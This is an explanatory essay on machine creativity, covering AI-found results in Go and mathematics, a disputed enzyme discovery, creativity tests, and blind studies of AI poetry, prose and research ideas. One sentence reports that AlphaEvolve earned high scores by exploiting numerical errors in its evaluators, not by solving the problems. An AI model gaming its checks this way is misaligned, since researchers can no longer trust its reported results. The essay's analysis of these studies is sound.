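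Ramez Naam (2026) cites contrary evidence in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. On his reading, OpenAI's models have made little progress on the company's real research tasks, even while their scores elsewhere have risen. If so, better models may be speeding up the coding around research without getting much better at research itself, and the feedback would weaken once most of the coding was automated. His evidence concerns OpenAI and METR's concerns Anthropic, so each could be right about the company it covers.

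Later measurements could help decide between these views. If r is well below 1, Anthropic's pace should level off, even as Claude writes nearly all the code and leads a larger share of the research. If r is above 1, the pace should keep rising from one generation of models to the next, even if chips and staff grow no faster than before. Outsiders could check this only if the companies publish their internal models' scores and the compute and staff behind each one. These are among the figures developers are most reluctant to share.

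## Case reports of new solutions found by machines

Research can speed up without producing new ideas, so measuring its pace does little to test the claim that machines cannot originate anything. A single product that is both new and valuable would refute the strong form of that claim, which is why people argue so much about individual cases.

A case report can show that something happened once, but not how often it happens. Suppose a system solves 1% of the problems people give it. If they give it 300, it has a 95% chance of solving at least one, and a company that announces only the success will make the system look far more reliable than it is. Case reports may also leave out how people chose the problem and steered the work. A solution that looks new may already have been published in an old journal that nobody checked.

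### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol in Seoul and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it played a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Go teachers had long taught that the third line is for securing territory and the fourth for building influence towards the centre. Pressing down from the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, so strong players rarely considered it that early in a game. One commentator first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he resigned after move 211.

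David Silver, who led the project, later reported that AlphaGo's network trained to predict human moves had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search through possible continuations rated it highly.

Move 37 impressed people because it was good as well as improbable. Improbable moves are easy to produce, since most legal moves in Go are ones no expert would play. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised DeepMind, called it beautiful and "not a human move". Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. Lee won the fourth game, and AlphaGo had also rated his best move in it at about 1 in 10,000.

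AlphaGo's win could be verified from the rules, but people had to judge which move deserved the credit, and they picked this one out of roughly 500 that AlphaGo played in the match. Still, some of the world's best players had not expected the move and came to admire it, which is good evidence that it was new and valuable.

AlphaGo, which played move 37 against Lee, first trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The move is evidence that a system trained to predict human moves can also find a good one that it predicts a human would be very unlikely to play. People often cite it as proof that a program can learn without human examples, but they are confusing AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, which came a year later. The unfamiliar corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found are better evidence of originality without human examples.

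Shin and colleagues measured how human play changed after Go programs overtook people. They used a strong Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves, played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, with the alternatives to each. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after the programs pulled ahead. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good.

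Because a Go program scored the moves, a player who memorised moves that programs often play would score better without understanding them. The timing also doesn't distinguish the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the free programs that professionals soon began to train with. The study therefore supports the view that programs changed professional play, but not that any single move did.

### Cap sets and matrix multiplication

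In mathematics, a computer can often check an answer exactly, so there is less need to rely on experts' impressions. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are related to the card game Set. The game has 81 cards, and players look for three that form a "set". The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20. Mathematicians ask the same question about versions of the game with more features on each card. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 without a set, while the largest previously known had 496.

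The researchers chose the problem and wrote the program that checked the answers. Only four of their 140 runs found a collection of 512, and each run discarded a huge number of programs. Because the check is exact, a collection of 512 is valid however many attempts it took, so the failures mostly add computing time.

Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project and had earlier helped to prove an upper limit for the problem, said that he learned something from studying FunSearch's programs. In one of them, the researchers noticed a symmetry that they had not known about. They then limited the search to symmetric solutions, which led to a better result in higher dimensions. Mathematicians had known collections that grow roughly as fast as 2.2180^n for n features, and the project raised this rate to 2.2202^n. The proven upper limit is about 2.756^n, so most of the gap remains.

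AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The obvious method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 49. Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve's result as the first improvement on that count in 56 years.

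Readers soon pointed to older methods by Shmuel Winograd, from the 1960s, which also needs 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman, from 1970, which needs only 46. But both assume that a × b equals b × a. This is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so these methods can't multiply a large matrix by cutting it into blocks and treating each block as a number. AlphaEvolve's method can, as can Strassen's. The claim of novelty therefore holds only among methods that work on blocks, which is narrower than the headlines suggested. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, and within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need them.

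AlphaEvolve's designers also reported their other attempts. Across 54 matrix sizes, the system beat the best known method in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and did worse in two.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system found the best known answer in most cases and a better one in several. The mathematicians chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and often put expert hints into the prompts, which helped. They also had to repair evaluators when AlphaEvolve got high scores by exploiting numerical errors instead of solving the problem. As with FunSearch, some of the value came from people studying the output. Tao, for example, developed one of the constructions further by hand.

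### Erdős problems with answers in the library

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

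Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and OpenAI's staff deleted most of the posts. The search was still useful, and Tao thought that such literature searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

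The mistake was about whether the solutions were new, which no program can fully check. A proof checker would not have caught it, because the solutions were valid.

Tony Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Google system 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and reported the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The system checked its own answers and put forward about 200 for experts to grade. The experts judged 137 to be fundamentally wrong. Many of the rest were correct only under a reading that made the question trivial, and just 13 answered what Erdős had meant to ask. Of these 13, five were apparently new solutions, and eight were to problems that somebody had already solved in print. Feng and colleagues also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone realising.

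Five problems out of 700 is less than 1%, which would be a poor record for a tool that people had to trust blindly. But if the strong claim were true, the number would be zero.

In a result OpenAI announced in May 2026, one of its models disproved a better-known conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He placed the points on a suitable grid and got a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the disproof was the first time a language model had settled a problem that was even somewhat famous. Mathematicians had tried Erdős's question for 80 years, so an overlooked solution in the literature is much less likely than it was for the obscure problems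 of October.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a flow. It is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, driven by a smooth outside force.

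According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their newest model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The model worked as many agents, which are copies of it that can run code and send messages. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof.

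| Human input | In the Navier–Stokes work |
|---|---|
| Goal | OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions of each to different groups, some looking for a proof and some for a disproof. |
| Verifier | Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours. |
| Training data | Whatever the model had trained on, and a stored copy of the internet that the agents could read. |
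| Architecture and learning rule | OpenAI's researchers supplied these, and switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. |
| Search procedure | Staff moved agents between problems, encouraged varied approaches and passed useful ideas from one group to another. |
| Choice of results to keep | Staff decided which problem deserved more computing. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick out the most useful ideas. |

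OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, the mathematics came from the agents and from what they had learned or read, while staff managed the search. Their management mattered because someone noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes look promising.

Unusually, the number of attempts is fairly clear. The model tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

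It is harder to say how much of the idea was new. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, with help from Codex and Claude. They built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun (Computational Complexity, 2026). The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had in fact found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force, which Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes.

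Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained drafts of the project, and said he got no answer to that question. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and its Euler result has no outside force while the pair's does. These differences make copying less likely, though a model could still have picked up a general approach.

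The rumour may have helped even if no data leaked. A mathematician who hears that a rival has solved a problem knows that it is worth a serious attempt. OpenAI heard the rumour from people, and the rumour was wrong about what had been solved.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the proof by far the most important from an AI model up to that time, and reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that it is correct. But James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Martin Hairer, who works on related equations, said everyone had agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem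 to be solved.

The proof is valuable in the sense that it settles an important question, but at first it gave other mathematicians few ideas to use. That could change as people rewrite it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from a test in which staff gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For most results, the model followed one fixed procedure that took about three hours of computing on average.

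This is better evidence than a single success because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it tried and mostly did not adjust the method to each one. If every family answered one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9%. However, OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish and did not release the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The prompts would help show whose ideas these were, since a prompt could contain anything from the question alone to most of a strategy. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts.

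The 9% figure also depends on the proofs being correct. Many came with Lean versions, but a company representative said about half the results had not been fully verified, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some revisions concerned missing or faulty citations, which affect whether the results can be considered new as well as whether they are correct.

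One claimed result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It was an exception to the fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it "a colossal shock" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* and said he had never expected to see such a proof in his lifetime.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper.

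Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Here the statement was the existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the checks that volunteers ran in the first two days. They compiled the whole archive, searched it for hidden assumptions, confirmed that the library files were the official ones, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

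Correctness is therefore hardly in doubt, but Lean can't check who had which idea. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. The approach derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem about curves. One ingredient of that method has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating that ingredient with a long chain of transformations. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he had not yet mastered the parts it worked out.

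Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, so he had an interest in giving Claude the credit. But mathematicians rarely volunteer that they don't understand their own proof, and the admission fits his account of who did what. The saved conversations would be better evidence. If his account is right, this is a strong case against the view that the person supplies the ideas and the model only carries them out.

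Alpöge guided the machine by choosing the problem and the approach and recognising which directions were worth pursuing. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who checked the code himself, called the proof "a human triumph" because people had developed Lean, language models and the mathematics behind them. He also suggested that the most important step in the proof was building a machine that can think. The two remarks are compatible because people can deserve credit for building a system that then has an idea of its own.

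A claim of priority for Alessandro Maria Masullo came within hours. He had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, Understanding AI reports. If his proof holds up, a person proved the theorem first. Claude's chain of transformations could still be new, because two proofs of the same theorem can use quite different ideas. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

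On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. The proof relies on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released, so it does not have the same standing as the Riemann proof.

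### An enzyme system with a disputed discoverer

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so it is harder to verify a discovery there and to establish when it was made. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and a repeating pattern of DNA next to the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes, and Anthropic suggested that the new system might also lead to an editing tool.

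Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of these enzymes. That gave the system more freedom than the mathematicians had given theirs. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the search started from more than 200,000 enzymes. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500, which were then narrowed to 20, and one agent noticed the repeats. Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory experiments afterwards.

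Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. No journal had reviewed the work, but Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called it "genuinely intriguing" in a quotation that Anthropic published.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published, but for three years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had told it their main findings. He said that more than a year earlier they had identified what Anthropic called Claude's key contribution. He worried that Anthropic had used their work to train later models, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*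 (2026). Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

The similarity of the findings is weak evidence of a leak, because anyone who looks closely at the same public DNA sequences may see the same repeats. But outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's denial without access to its training data. A useful test would be to run the same search with a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre's group shared its findings. If that model also picked out the repeats, the group's conversations could not have been the source.

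If both sides are telling the truth, Claude found the pattern independently, but Mestre's group found it first. In Boden's terms, the discovery would be P-creative, new to Claude, but not H-creative. Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme itself was in the earlier literature. A search of published work would have prevented the Erdős mistake, but it could not have revealed that Mestre's group already knew about the repeats, because the group had not published them.

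## Creativity tests and judgments by people

A single proof or enzyme is little evidence of what a system typically produces. Psychologists test ordinary creativity by giving many people the same small tasks, and researchers now give these tests to language models. Other researchers ask readers or experts to judge poems, prose and research ideas without knowing who or what produced them. Both methods compare a system's typical output with that of a group of people. Most of this output is P-creative at best, since few answers to a test question are new in history.

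### How the tests work

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to give many different answers to an open question. In the alternative uses task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford devised, people list uses for an everyday object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick. Building a house with it is a typical answer, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters usually judge the answers by hand, and they don't always agree.

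The Torrance tests, named after the psychologist E. Paul Torrance, include six verbal tasks. People ask questions about a picture, guess the causes and the consequences of what it shows, improve a product such as a toy train, list unusual uses for an object, and imagine what would follow from an improbable event. Scorers count the relevant answers (fluency), the different kinds of answer (flexibility) and the answers that few other people give (originality). Someone who lists ten uses for a brick, eight of them things to build, scores high on fluency but low on flexibility.

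The Divergent Association Task, from 2021, needs no raters. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program looks up each word's vector, a list of numbers worked out from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the words are, and the score is

100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words

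If the cosines between three words were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be 80. The usual version counts only the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, and most people score between 50 and 100. The test is quick and objective, but it covers only the first half of the standard definition of creativity, because the score depends on how far apart the words are and not on whether they are apt or useful.

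### GPT-4 takes the Torrance tests

*The originality of machines* (Guzik, Byrge and Gilde, 2023) reports an early result that people still cite. The researchers gave the six verbal tasks to GPT-4 in eight separate sessions and to 24 students taking business courses. Assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand so that the testing company's scorers could not tell which came from the machine. The table gives each group's average percentile relative to 2,718 earlier test-takers of college age and above.

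| Measure | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 99 | 61 |
| Flexibility | 97 | 57 |
| Originality | 99 | 59 |

The blind scoring and the choice of test were strengths, because the company keeps the questions secret and GPT-4 had probably never seen them. But the students had a time limit, while GPT-4 had only a limit on the number of answers. Long lists help raise the originality score, which increases with every original answer, but they can't explain the whole difference. In the task about an improbable event, the scorers accepted 95% of GPT-4's answers as original, compared with 24% of the students'. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, also found GPT-4 more original than 151 people after allowing for the number of answers.

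Eight sessions with GPT-4 are more like one person taking the test eight times than like eight people, so a statistical test that treats them as eight separate test-takers exaggerates the evidence. GPT-4 was also less impressive in flexibility, the ability to change direction. Its flexibility did not differ significantly from the students' in guessing causes, guessing consequences or improving a product.

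### Average and top scorers

The largest comparison is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, Scientific Reports, January 2026). It compared the scores of 100,000 people on the unrelated-words test with 500 answers from each of a range of models. GPT-4 and several newer models, released up to June 2025, beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. None of the models reached the average of the top half of the people, and the top tenth were further ahead still.

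The average score of the top half of people is a high standard. Zhuo and colleagues report a mean of 80.9 and a standard deviation of 6.6 for another 26,585 people who took the test. If those scores follow a bell curve, the top half average about 86, which only about one person in five exceeds. A model could therefore outscore three quarters of people and still score below the top half's average. The comparison also selects people by the same score it compares, so the top half includes some who were lucky that day, while the model's average includes its bad answers. The best human scorers are probably ahead of these models, but by less than the published gap.

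The average may also not represent people in general, because the 100,000 people found the test through news reports, social media or friends and chose to take it. GPT-4's score also depends on its settings. At its most random setting, it scored above 72% of the people in this sample. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, had found that it scored above 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word.

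Later results continue this pattern. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models outscored average people in most independent comparisons, by between 0.5 and 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average model answer ranked above 69% of people at the low end of that range and more than 99% at the high end. The range is so wide that the experiments are unlikely to all measure the same advantage. According to the review, the best people still lead in large samples.

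In October 2026, Zhuo and colleagues published results for 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models generally did better at naming unrelated words and writing film plots, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The curve they fitted to the word scores peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls, but this isn't evidence of a decline, because a curve of that type has to turn down somewhere and the sizes of the commercial models are guesses. The results do suggest that companies can't count on raising these scores by building bigger models.

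### Whether a test for people works on a machine

Citing the Torrance results, Langland-Hassan argues that anyone who denies that GPT-4 is creative must hold either that the test is invalid or that it is valid only for people, and he finds both positions awkward. The second seems quite reasonable, however. Psychologists test intelligence partly by seeing how many digits someone can repeat, which works because human short-term memory is small. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, point out that the same test would be inappropriate for a machine without that limit.

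The unrelated-words test has a similar problem. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words by their measured distances. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models beat the random words. They used non-standard word vectors, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Nobody would call a random draw creative, but a person naming unrelated words has to resist associations, such as "cat" after "dog", so a person's high score is some evidence of how their mind works.

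Nakajima and colleagues repaired the test by adding a cue. The ten words must differ from each other but all relate to the cue, so random words now fail. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". On this version, the smaller model families often did best, while the more advanced ones chose more fitting but less varied words.

The tests are only modestly valid even for people. Schapiro and colleagues review evidence that scores for unrelated words correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with scores for alternative uses, which in turn correlate at only about 0.2 with people's own reports of creative achievement. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the differences between people.

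Schapiro and colleagues gave the tests to 55 models and compared the scores with other measures of creative work. Scores on the unrelated-words test correlated with three measures of creative writing at between 0.49 and 0.76, and the relationship remained after they allowed for the models' general ability. Two of the three measures use language models as judges, which may share the biases of the models they mark, but the third uses votes by people. Scores on another test, which asks for the one word that links "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" (cheese), mostly reflected general ability. None of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers would be.

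A high score on a creativity test is some evidence that a model writes well, but very little evidence that it thinks like a high-scoring person. Judging finished work avoids part of this problem, because readers can say whether a poem is good without a theory of how it was produced.

### Poems and prose without a label

In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five were imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and were more likely to judge the imitations human-written than the poets' own work. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and generally rated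 the imitations higher.

Porter and Machery used the first five poems that the model produced for each poet rather than choosing the best, which makes the result more impressive than an exhibition of selected work. However, most participants rarely read poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of real poems for machine incoherence. If so, the experiment shows that a fairly weak model could write verse that casual readers enjoy, but not that it was as good a poet as Eliot.

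Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) found in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* that expert readers can disagree sharply with casual ones. They asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same, at first from prompts containing instructions and examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. The 159 readers, some of them experts, compared pairs of human and machine passages without knowing which was which.

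The table gives the experts' preferences as odds ratios. A value of 1 means no preference, a lower value favours the human writers, and a higher one favours the machine.

| What the experts judged | Prompted models | ChatGPT trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The experts strongly preferred the human writers' work to that of the prompted models, while the lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the models were given extra training, both groups preferred the models' writing. The best software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those written after the extra training, which had apparently removed the patterns that made the text detectable.

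This is strong evidence against the idea that experts will always find machine prose inferior. It is weaker evidence of originality, because the task was to imitate another writer, and the training data came from the author whose style the readers admired. In Boden's terms, a successful imitation explores an existing style. Determining how closely such passages follow the training text requires comparing the two. Short passages also avoid the difficulties of plot and structure. In an earlier study by Chakrabarty, cited by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, language models' stories passed a set of creative-writing tests three to ten times less often than professional writers' stories.

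### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research idea needs to work as well as sound original, so it is a good case for comparing first impressions with results. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a similar style, and 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed them blind.

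The reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty and the machine's ideas 5.64, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. When one of the researchers picked the machine's best ideas by hand, the average rose only to 5.81. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, though not by enough to rule out chance. The human writers probably didn't offer their best work. Most had come up with their idea for the study, and on average they rated it as only slightly better than their usual ones.

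In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human or a machine idea. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Ratings fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap found in the first study, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures.

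Random assignment makes it unlikely that the machine's ideas went to weaker researchers, though with 43 projects a few good or bad ones could shift the averages. The result suggests that some of the novelty reviewers saw on paper came from ideas that experienced researchers would have dropped because they wouldn't work. It also casts doubt on other research that rates ideas without trying them. This includes nearly all the creativity tests, which might, for example, give points for an unusual use for a brick without checking whether it is practical.

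### One good answer and a varied body of work

In the first of these two studies, Si and colleagues also found that the system often repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. A reader who sees only one of the 200 may find it original without noticing the lack of variety.

Schapiro and colleagues distinguish point creativity, the ability to give one answer that connects distant ideas, from distributional creativity, the ability to keep giving different answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model on the unrelated-words test, but it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40. In the older comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in over 90% of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

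The human figure comes from many different people, while the figures for models come from asking one model repeatedly in new sessions. A person who took the test 40 times would also repeat some words, and would repeat more if they had no memory of earlier attempts, as is the case for a model in a new session. The fairest test would therefore compare a model with one person who had no such memory. But a model's repetition still matters in practice because many people use the same model, as when a whole class asks one chatbot for help.

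Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that different models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, they collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The models came from competing companies, so a user who switches from one to another may get much the same idea. Likely causes are similar training text and the training of one model on another's output.

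Part of the sameness seems to come from training done after the base model is built. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The later training raised the average unrelated-words score from 77.4 to 81.4, but reduced the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97. This resembles sharpening, in which a model's first attempt improves while its attempts become less varied. They also found that more capable models tended to give less varied answers to the open-ended questions Jiang and colleagues collected (a correlation of −0.59), so improving other abilities will not necessarily reduce the sameness.

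People who use these systems can also start to produce work that is more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a very short story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised the average rating for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on the unrelated-words test gained most, and those who had scored high gained little or nothing.

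Stories by writers who could ask the model for one idea were also 10.7% more similar to each other than stories by people working alone. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, since it made the story better, but the collection lost variety. Judges rating stories one at a time could not have noticed this. In this experiment, people wrote the stories and the model supplied ideas, so the loss of variety came from people using the model for creative work as much as from what the model did by itself.

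These findings matter if creativity is the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, because a model that writes one good poem and then slight variations on it has shown less creativity than the first poem suggests. Not every system has this problem. AlphaEvolve, for example, works from a store of its earlier attempts, while the chatbots in these experiments started each time with no record of theirs. Most chatbot users also never see what other users received.

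### What people attribute to a machine

People judge a work differently when they know that a machine produced it. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some participants that the poems were by people, others that they were by AI, and the rest nothing about who wrote them. Participants rated the poems lower when they believed that AI had written them, whoever the real author was.

Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, isolated the effect of the label more cleanly. They showed people AI-generated pictures, each labelled at random as the work of a person or of AI. The same pictures earned higher ratings with the human label, and the difference was greater for how profound or valuable a picture seemed than for how much people liked it. Some of this is prejudice, but it may not all be. If part of a picture's worth lies in what somebody was trying to express,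 then learning that nobody was is a reason to value it less, though not to call its composition less original.

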